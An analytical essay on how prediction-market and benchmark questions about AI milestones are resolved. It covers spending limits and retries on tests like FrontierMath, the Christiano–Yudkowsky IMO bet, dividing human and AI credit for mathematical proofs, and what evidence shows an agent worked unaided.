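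The rules of a 2026 Manifold market on when a model will reach 95% on OSWorld-Verified cover this risk. The market resolves N/A if the developers substantially modify the test. This protects traders if the test is completely replaced, but the developers edit it continually, so someone may still have to decide how many small edits count as a substantial change.

### What changed in the 2026 survey

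AI Digest's survey for 2026 kept both conditions and still disallowed pass@k on at least two of its tests, including the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* sets out the new rule, which defines cost more precisely. The rule counts expenses such as renting processors, as well as wages and computing, and gives a method for estimating what it would have cost for people to do the work.

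Suppose a test has five questions that people could solve for $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and an AI solves three of them. The method works like this:

1. Rank the questions by what they would cost people to solve. If people failed a question, include the extra cost they would need to succeed.
2. Add up the cheapest three, since the AI solved three. This gives $600, whichever three it actually solved.
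3. For each of the two questions the AI did not solve, add the highest cost among those cheapest three, which is $300. This brings the total to $1,200.

The AI can therefore spend up to $1,200 on the whole test. Without the third step, it would have only $600, which would also have to cover its failed attempts, while the people's failures would cost nothing. The method assumes that a person would give up on any question after spending $300.

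The new rule also lets the resolver count results from tests run after 2026, provided that the model was released in 2026 and the late testing gave it no unfair advantage. For example, the scaffold should have been available in 2026. The rule names Lifland as the final judge, a role he already had in 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The same conditions apply in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* This market follows the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time a person would need.

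A wage limit becomes very generous for long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated in 2026 that public models could complete half of certain easily checked programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate assumes a budget of roughly what the person would cost. At $40 an hour, a 160-hour month gives a budget of $6,400, which could pay for many attempts. The same essay estimated that the tasks AI could complete with 90% reliability were much shorter.

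### FrontierMath with and without a spending limit

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* accepts "any fully-automated computer method" and sets no limit on computing. A trader asked Barnett whether there was a maximum budget. According to an AI summary of his comment, now included in the market's description, models can use any amount of computing.

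Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* similarly considered runs of a week or more "fair game", although it also required realistic deployment constraints.

The wage limit made AI Digest's question on FrontierMath harder to judge. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues listed o3 at 24% and marked the score as unconfirmed because they were unsure what the run had cost. They arrived at 24%, their best guess, by interpolating between estimated costs for o3 and for people.

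OpenAI later reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, using its own scaffold. Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* argued over whether this should count, because it was more than double Epoch AI's score for the same model. One trader, bens, compared the result to taking a school exam ten times with unlimited time and internet access and keeping only the best score. Another, Bayesian, thought the model had probably made many attempts and compared them without seeing the correct answer, which Bayesian considered more like "5 years of thinking straight" than like cheating.

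If Bayesian was right about the method, the result would meet Barnett's criteria for a valid score, because his market requires only that no person takes part. Resolving AI Digest's market also required knowing how much the attempts had cost. bens was right that the 32% score was weak evidence of whether o3-mini was better than another model tested with less computing, but neither market was about that comparison.

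The number of attempts can greatly affect scores on this test. In the same discussion, Daniel Reeves mentioned an Epoch AI analysis that pooled the leading models and gave them unlimited retries. He suggested that together they could get as high as 70%, but another trader pointed out that this was an upper bound and that their combined score was 57%. The survey's question resolved at 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Reeves noted that retries are less of a cheat here than on most tests because the answers are almost impossible to guess. However, someone still has to recognise the correct answer, and a mathematician working on a new problem has no answer key to check against.

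Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved NO. By June 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that a score on the benchmark's three easier tiers would reach 80% that year. Barnett's market may therefore resolve YES on a run that someone with an ordinary budget could have paid for.

### The Olympiad bet

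The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and three problems in each. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, discussed whether an AI would soon win a gold medal. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written by Christiano, gives their probabilities that this would happen at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, which were 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for an AI that could win gold.

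Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The bet also gave AI four attempts, one at each year's contest. Christiano worried in the comments that one of the four papers might happen to suit a machine. A former competitor gave the example of the 2015 contest, in which a specialised program might have scored 35 points out of 42 while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. If the chance of gold had been the same each year and the years were independent, Christiano's 8% would have meant about 2% per contest, since 1 − 0.98⁴ is about 8%.

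Austin, a Manifold user, made a market on the bet that would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A trader asked Yudkowsky how he would rule if an AI won gold but nobody knew how much computing time it had spent on each problem. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled and write it up for the market. The market's resolution therefore depended on the two men agreeing how to apply its strict written time limits.

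### A new model on an old paper

Early in 2025, a trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 paper, since a gold score could settle the market months before the next contest. AdamK argued that the original discussion had named all four years and allowed until the end of 2025, so a new model could take an old paper if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems.

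Another trader, Eric Neyman, disagreed on Manifold, citing the condition that the AI be built before the IMO. He thought the market should clearly resolve NO if o3 won gold on the 2024 paper but no model built before the 2025 contest won gold in that contest, since no AI would have met the condition.

Neyman's reading fits the text better. The condition is also easier to check than AdamK's alternative, because anyone can compare a model's completion date with the exam date, while only the company can search its training data. Another Manifold trader expected that by December 2025 models would certainly be able to get gold on the 2025 paper because they would have trained on it, and worried that a company would then claim to have filtered out the solutions.

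Christiano settled the argument by writing that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, because his criterion had been "an AI system built before the IMO", and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. According to a longer comment on Manifold, evidently also Christiano's, he would concede if an AI built before July 15, 2025 solved enough problems completely to win gold and there was a credible public announcement. The AI could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. If it used ordinary language, it could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one for scoring.

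This is the same distinction as on OSWorld, where an agent can make many attempts if it picks the final one itself. The distinction is harder to apply to formal proofs. In another market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a trader argued that an AI should get only one chance at each problem because people do. Another replied that a billion attempts would be fine for formal proofs. A proof-checking program can identify a correct proof during the exam without an answer key, so the agent can achieve its pass@k score without help. But the students have no such program, so using one might be an unfair advantage under AI Digest's first condition. The Manifold market imposed the human time limit and explicitly set no other limit on computing.

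### Three days in 2024, exam time in 2025

Two AI companies reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in July 2025. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its experimental model worked through the official problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Google DeepMind announced its result, from a version of Gemini, two days after OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five problems.

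DeepMind's silver-medal result the year before came under much easier conditions. In the company's account, which Willison quotes, people first translated the problems into a formal language. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 then solved four of the six, taking minutes on one problem and up to three days on the others. Three days is 16 times as long as the session in which a student has to attempt three problems. Even if the systems had scored enough points for gold, they would not have met the bet's time controls. The translation would also have raised the question of human help, although it happened before the run and did not explain how to solve anything.

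Gold in 2025 was therefore a much clearer success for an AI working alone. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found that the five problems the two models solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved in 2024. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was significantly harder, so each scored 35 points, just enough for gold.

The bet had no spending limit, so neither company had to show that its run cost less than paying a mathematician. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said that its model used only general-purpose techniques and was not specific to the IMO, but a model built only for the IMO would also have counted under the bet's rules.

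After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter on Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market rose to 93% and later resolved YES, "with Paul confirming", as another commenter put it. Christiano's confirmation was enough under the market's rules, so the resolver did not need to rule separately on time or computing.

The related Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that some members of the public could use before the contest. Its creator, Lovre, resolved it NO on July 29, based on tests by the evaluation project MathArena in which no public model came close to gold. A trader then cited a new paper as possible evidence for YES and asked whether people should have more time to try clever prompts on the older models.

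Lovre refused to count the paper because its authors had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He joked that any model would solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. The model was old enough to qualify, but people had written the prompts after the answers were public and could have passed on what they knew without meaning to.

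He offered that, if a single prompting strategy got gold from one of these models on the 2025 paper and gold or nearly gold on the 2026 one, he would refund YES traders twice what they would have won. This would be a fair test of the strategy if people finalized the prompts before the 2026 problems came out. Christiano's condition that the AI be "built before" the exam does not clearly cover prompts and scaffolds. A stricter version would require the developer to finish those before the exam too.

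## Mathematical proofs produced by people and AI together

A contestant at the Mathematical Olympiad is given a problem and submits an answer, so there is little doubt about who deserves credit. In research, a mathematician may choose the problem, suggest a strategy, discard the bad drafts and rewrite the good one, while an AI does the rest of the work. Whoever resolves a forecasting question then has to decide how much a person can contribute before the proof no longer counts as the AI's.

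### What a person can contribute

- Choosing the problem means deciding what the AI should work on and which version of the statement to give it.
- Supplying an idea means giving the AI mathematics it did not have, such as a strategy or an intermediate result. In the digit-sum proof, the need for lots of zeros was an idea of this kind.
- Directing the search means telling the AI which approaches to pursue, or moving computing power between them, in light of what it has produced so far.
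- Selecting means picking the best of several attempts.
- Checking means looking for errors and reporting them to the AI.
- Writing up means turning a complete argument into something other mathematicians can read.

Nearly every proof also relies on earlier published work, which people contributed without knowing what anyone would use it for.

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. This shows whether a proof is correct, but not whether a person or an AI deserves credit for the idea.

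### How the markets divide the credit

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. A user called AlanTuring wrote the rules for Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* The rules allow people to "design, train, fine‑tune or prompt" the model, but require the AI to produce the complete logical argument autonomously, with "no new mathematical insights" from people.

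The same rules allow people to help only by setting up the AI, curating public training data and verifying formatting. This list omits prompting, and a companion market, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, doesn't mention prompting at all. Read literally, the companion market's rules would prevent anyone from telling the AI which problem to solve.

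A third market, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, had a stricter early version that barred any human assistance "during the solution process". Its later text matches the 2030 market's. One trader there asked why AI would solve a problem before AI and humans together did, and thought the price should be 5% at most. This is a good reason not to expect a YES under any strict rule on credit. People working with an AI can use everything it can do and add their own ideas, so the first proof will probably be a joint one unless people have little left to add.

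The mathematician Floris van Doorn's Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, uses a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. A collaboration is probably not enough for the market to resolve YES unless the AI did "an overwhelming amount of the work (>90%)". The rules allow people to rewrite an essentially complete proof in more readable prose. In March 2026 van Doorn added that if human-written work less than three months old is essential to a proof, he might treat the proof as a collaboration. Older work does not count against the AI.

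Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* has the most lenient of these rules. P vs NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A proof by a human researcher with AI help counts as long as the AI came up with a key part of it. The proof doesn't count if a person has the critical insight and the AI only verifies it. It must also be the first proof, so a later AI proof would not count if people had already solved the problem without AI.

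The table compares the three rules. Where the wording is silent, the entry is an interpretation.

| Human contribution | Millennium market for 2030 | Van Doorn | P vs NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Supplying an idea | Not allowed | Counts towards the human share | Allowed if the AI supplies a key part |
| Directing the search | Allowed if the prompts add no insight | Counts towards the human share | Allowed |
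| Selecting | Unclear | Counts towards the human share | Allowed |
| Checking | Formatting only | Counts towards the human share | Allowed |
| Writing up | Formatting only | Allowed if the argument was essentially complete | Allowed |
| Earlier published work | Presumably allowed | Allowed if at least three months old | Allowed unless it already solves the problem |

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

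OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what its staff did:

1. On September 1 they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Two versions asked for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and two for a disproof.
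3. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
4. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
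5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

That group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

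OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the computing cost several million dollars. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million at that rate, several times the prize. None of the markets above limits spending, so the cost doesn't affect how they resolve.

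The Euler solution, the new model and the shared insights all reached agents after the effort had started, so each was an intervention. According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the staff directed the search but passed along only the agents' own ideas. Their choices still gave the agents information, since the staff would not have sent the Euler solution to the Navier–Stokes agents if the Euler agents had failed.

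### Whose ideas did the agents use?

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which already contained the general strategy they followed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. The two mathematicians built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into one solution that blows up.

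Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed to make the outside force smooth, as the Millennium problem requires. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, much as adding infinitely many smooth waves can give a jagged curve. OpenAI's agents managed to get a smooth combined force.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had done the same for the Euler equations. They had worked on related problems for most of a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a breakthrough on August 15. They announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about them, although they had not solved Navier–Stokes.

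Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained the pair's drafts. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that Bubeck told reporters the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The magazine also reported that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

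That similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams could have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The different Euler proof is some evidence against a leak. The rumour certainly influenced OpenAI. Willison compares it with computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can prompt someone to set agents looking for it. Believing that a problem has a solution is useful even if the belief is mistaken, as it partly was here. But the rumour influenced which problems the staff chose, and every rule in the table leaves that choice to people.

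The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed the debt to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng. It noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

### Applying the rules to the proof

The proof probably meets the condition on insights in the Millennium market for 2030. The problem statement was public, the strategy was old, and the material that staff passed between groups came from agents. A strict resolver could object that trying the Euler equations first was itself a mathematical insight. That objection seems too harsh, since working on an easier version of a hard problem is standard advice for students, and the connection between the two sets of equations was already known.

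The condition on training data is harder to apply. The market allows people to curate "publicly available training data", and private Codex sessions are not publicly available. A strict reading would cast doubt on the result because OpenAI cannot rule out that those sessions influenced it. The same reading would cast doubt on almost any model from a company that trains on user data, which AlanTuring probably did not intend.

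The earlier wording for 2035, which required no human assistance during the solution process, would exclude the run because the staff moved agents and passed on results throughout. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has similar wording, and whether the run counts under it depends on what "operating independently" means for 10,000 agents whose human managers reassign them. Each agent may have worked without a person reading its output, but the effort as a whole did not run independently.

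Navier–Stokes is not on van Doorn's list, so it can't resolve his market, but it is still a useful test of his rules. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's main results were more than three months old and would not count against the AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough was less than a month old, so a leak of their drafts could have made the proof count as a collaboration. Even then, van Doorn would have to decide whether drafts produced with a great deal of AI help were "human-written".

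Another rule he added in March requires a proof of the strongest version when a problem has several. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force, and a blowup without one would be a stronger result, so the proof might not have met this rule even if the AI had done all the work.

The Navier–Stokes proof easily satisfies the wording of the P vs NP question. The agents made the force smooth, which was a key part of the proof, and nobody had solved the problem before them. The wording also allows for a human researcher with constructive help from AI, so doubts about human direction don't matter here.

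Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* sets a more demanding test of who had the main idea. The AI must have found the primary breakthrough autonomously, and somebody must be able to summarise that breakthrough in 5,000 words and 2,000 symbols. The summary must be good enough that a mathematician in the field who had received it a few years earlier could probably have finished the proof within a year without modern AI.

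Arguably, the primary breakthrough was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layered construction. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. But their construction would have trouble passing this test. They published a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force by 2023, and no mathematician working without AI completed the Navier–Stokes proof in the next three years. Few people used their approach, so this does not prove that it was insufficient. A summary of how the agents made the force smooth might well have been enough for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to finish the proof, which favours the AI.

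The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) concerns a single event, to which forecasters gave a 38% chance in November 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts as the next solution, a later proof with a clearer division of labour can't change the answer. In the Millennium market for 2030, by contrast, any qualifying proof before the deadline counts.

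### Waiting for a journal

Several of these markets also require formal recognition. The Millennium market for 2030 requires either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission", where CMI is the Clay Mathematics Institute. However, the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) state that it does not accept submissions. It considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute therefore could not consider a paper published in March 2028 until March 2030 at the earliest. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

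The journal route is quicker, but the market's deadline is ambiguous. The market resolves YES if a qualifying proof "becomes publicly available" before 2030. If a journal accepted OpenAI's proof in 2031, traders could disagree over whether a qualifying proof became public in 2026 or in 2031. The companion market on the year of the first solution avoids this by using the date of the peer-reviewed paper, but it might then resolve to 2027 or 2028 for a proof found in 2026.

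The paper must also show that an AI generated the proof. A referee can check a theorem from the manuscript alone, but would need the prompts and the agents' messages to check where the proof came from. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* instead requires the AI to be "credited as the principal solver". OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author, so a resolver would have to decide whether crediting OpenAI counts as crediting its model.

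### Ninety percent of what?

Van Doorn's rule gives a precise number but doesn't specify the unit. Suppose a mathematician spends 30 hours finding an idea that makes a hard problem manageable, and explains it to an AI in one paragraph. The AI then takes three hours to write a 40-page proof, finding for itself one more important idea that the proof needs.

- Measured by length, the AI did over 99% of the work.
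- Measured by ideas, it did 50%.
- Measured by hours, it did 3/33, or about 9%.

Counting hours gives a very different result for the Navier–Stokes run. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would contribute 880,000 agent-hours. Even if 50 people had worked all 88 hours without sleeping, they would have contributed 4,400 hours, and the AI's share would still be 99.5%. But an hour of an agent's time costs much less than an hour of a mathematician's, and many of the agents probably worked on approaches that failed. A company could also raise the AI's share by this measure just by running more agents, even if they added nothing to the proof.

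Comparing success rates is more informative. Suppose a person and an AI together would solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, while the AI alone would solve 10% and the person alone 5%. Removing the AI lowers the rate by 55 points and removing the person lowers it by 50. These drops total 105 points, more than the 60 to be divided, because problems that need both contributors are counted twice. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages what each contributor adds when joining first and when joining second. The AI gets (10 + 55)/2 = 32.5 points, about 54% of the 60, and the person gets (5 + 50)/2 = 27.5.

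If the person could never succeed alone, the AI would have to solve more than 48% of the problems by itself to exceed 90% by this measure. That threshold is four-fifths of its success rate with help. The measure is a sensible interpretation of van Doorn's rule, but estimating it requires many problems or many reruns, and a famous conjecture is usually resolved only once.

The Jacobian conjecture, which is on his list, has been disproved since he wrote the rule. Fortune (2026) traces it to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. It concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another, and says that other polynomials can undo them if a certain measure of how they stretch space is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample with three variables and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

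Checking a counterexample like this is routine algebra, but its length does not show whether Claude found it from the problem statement alone or whether Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, had spent days telling it where to look. The rule on multiple versions also applies, because a three-variable counterexample refutes the general conjecture but does not by itself settle the two-variable case. In April 2026, traders had given a 29% chance that AI would solve a problem on the list before 2027. For the question to resolve YES, van Doorn had to accept both that Claude had done enough of the work and that the version it solved counted.

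#### Epoch AI changes its label

Epoch AI, the research group that reviewed OSWorld, has had to make such rulings for its own collection of unsolved problems. It originally marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. In August 2026, it made two rulings on consecutive days that were hard to reconcile.

The first was about an algebra question involving a set of symmetries called the Mathieu group M23. One author of the solution said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI marked the question as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their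 places. The announcement of the matrix had credited three people and Claude, and Epoch AI promised to revise the label if the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

Both rulings relied heavily on the authors' own accounts of their work. A team can therefore lose the AI label by describing its collaboration in detail, while a team that has published little keeps it for the time being.

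On September 16, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis has to choose between human and AI, whereas its earlier default was human. On Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem*, the creator defers to Epoch AI on collaboration, according to an AI summary of a comment. A joint solution that would have pointed to NO in August would therefore probably have pointed to YES in October.

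A question could also accept any problem that Epoch AI lists as solved, regardless of how much of the work the AI did. Such a question would be very easy to resolve, but it would no longer measure whether AI can work without help.

### First Proof: a rule against prodding

A test can forbid people from contributing while the AI works, instead of dividing the credit for a finished proof. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten problems from their own research in a challenge called First Proof. They had solved each problem but had not published their proofs, and they gave everyone about a week to find solutions. According to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026), the rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding. This excludes hints and corrections, and probably telling the AI to "keep going".

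In the organisers' trials, AI models produced a confident-sounding proof for every problem, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth problem turned out to exist already. A sketch of a proof of the first problem had also been online, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps.

Outside entries were harder to assess. Several appeared to come from weeklong conversations between people and AI. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI".

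OpenAI entered proofs of all ten problems from an internal model. It first thought six were likely to be correct, then withdrew one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the human supervision as limited, but lists several kinds:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
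- They arranged a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts by human judgment.

The suggested strategies are hints, even though the model thought of them first, because a person chose which were worth another try. Asking for clarification is a much smaller form of help if the proof was already complete. But an expert who asks for more detail at one particular step may reveal where the gap is.

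OpenAI believed that five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct, three more than the organisers had obtained. Human help may not explain the difference, since the internal model was still in training that week. It solved the sixth problem and, two days later, the fourth. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Under the First Proof rules, its entry can't count as fully autonomous, but it is reasonable evidence that the model could do much of the mathematics.

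The organisers removed the companies' influence in a second round by running four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees assessed 39 proofs without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A problem counts as solved here if any of the four systems passed, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed scaffold and one attempt

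Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also fixed the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts. They start from the mathematician Terence Tao's criticism that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely publish the prompts that might show how much people guided the AI. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

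OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement did better than many on the first two counts by disclosing the number of tokens and stating that the agents had tried all the open Millennium problems. But one success among those problems does not give a meaningful success rate, because staff took agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, from a collection of problems that the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works in a published scaffold with no human guidance and no internet, but it can search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends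 after $300 or 72 hours of work.

People still contribute a great deal before the run. Bloom chose the problems, selected the best version when a problem had several, and approved the Lean statements. But these choices are public and the same for every model, and nobody can change them after seeing how an agent is doing. The proof checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement, so a resolver does not need to judge the mathematics.

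In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures (3%), and four other models solved none. The budget partly explains these scores. At the price Willison used for GPT-6 Astra, $300 buys about 6 million output tokens, and the Navier–Stokes effort used more than 20,000 times as many. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard results that nobody has put into Lean yet. A model with a low score might therefore solve more of the problems with more money or a mathematician's help.

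By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists official runs separately from the group's other attempts, which used larger budgets or different scaffolds, and from solutions found elsewhere. Many of the outside solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October. A forecasting question limited to the official runs could be resolved without estimating how much people and AI each contributed to a proof, but it would miss most of the AI successes that a question about solved conjectures is meant to capture.

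## Who decides that the agent succeeded, and on what evidence

In an official FrontierMath Erdős run, the resolver knows the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts before the agent starts. But most resolvers hear about a run only afterwards, from the people who carried it out. They then have to establish both that the result is correct and that nobody helped the agent reach it.

It is often easier to check that a result is correct than that the agent produced it unassisted. The engineer in the receipts example tried the program on 200 receipts, and anyone with a copy can try 200 more. But the totals would be just as correct if the engineer had written half the code. Similarly, a proof that passes Lean's checker could have been partly written by a person. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing the puzzle game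 cost $571 in tokens. A recording of the ending would prove that the game was finished, but to check that the model finished it autonomously, a resolver would need to see the scaffold and everything people typed during those 24 hours.

### Evidence that nobody helped

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A full log of the run | What people and the agent wrote and did during this run | Earlier runs, advice already in the scaffold, and anything somebody deleted |
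| A frozen scaffold | That nobody changed the software or prompts once the run began | Messages typed during the run, and help stored before it |
| A repeat by outsiders | That the agent can succeed without its developer present | Help stored in the scaffold, which the outsiders use too |

Developers usually keep the logs themselves. Someone who ran an agent 40 times and stepped in during the first 39 could publish a complete and accurate log of only the fortieth. Announcing each run before it starts would prevent this. A live stream also makes it hard to hide a restart, although viewers may not see changes to the code behind the game.

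A developer can prove that a scaffold stayed the same by publishing a hash of it before the run. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and changing a single character of a prompt would change the hash. Anyone who receives the files later can recompute the hash and compare, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the scaffold in advance.

A repeat by outsiders is very good evidence if it succeeds, but a failure proves little. Suppose a resolver is 50% confident that a developer's agent really worked alone. If it did, it should succeed in 30% of new runs. If it secretly needed help, it should succeed in only 5%. After one success by an outsider, the resolver's confidence should rise to

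(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 86%.

It should fall only to 42% after one failure, and to about 18% after five failures in a row.

Some runs are also impractical to repeat. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars, and because its proof is now public, an agent with an up-to-date copy of the internet could look up the proof.

A resolver will often have good evidence of the result but incomplete evidence about whether anyone helped the agent, so the criteria should state how the question resolves in that case. Metaculus accepts questions with a heavy burden of proof that favours NO, provided that there is a clear way to reach either answer. "Resolves YES only if the developer publishes the full log" meets that standard, but "Resolves YES if nobody helped" does not, because a lack of reported help doesn't prove that there was none.

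### Six kinds of resolver

The best-informed resolver is rarely the most neutral one. The table gives the usual position of each.

| Resolver | Knowledge | Interest in the outcome | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's creator | Knows what the question was meant to measure, but may not know the subject | May hold shares, on Manifold | Mostly what traders and developers post |
| A panel | Can include experts in the subject | Depends on who picks the members | Whatever the developer agrees to send |
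| The developer | Knows the run best | Usually gains from an announced success | Complete |
| A benchmark's owner | Knows the test and its flaws | Gains from attention to the test | Complete for runs it carries out itself |
| Platform staff | Know the rules, but seldom the subject | Little | Public sources, and not much time |
| An AI system | Broad but uneven | Its maker may have one | The public web, and any logs people supply |

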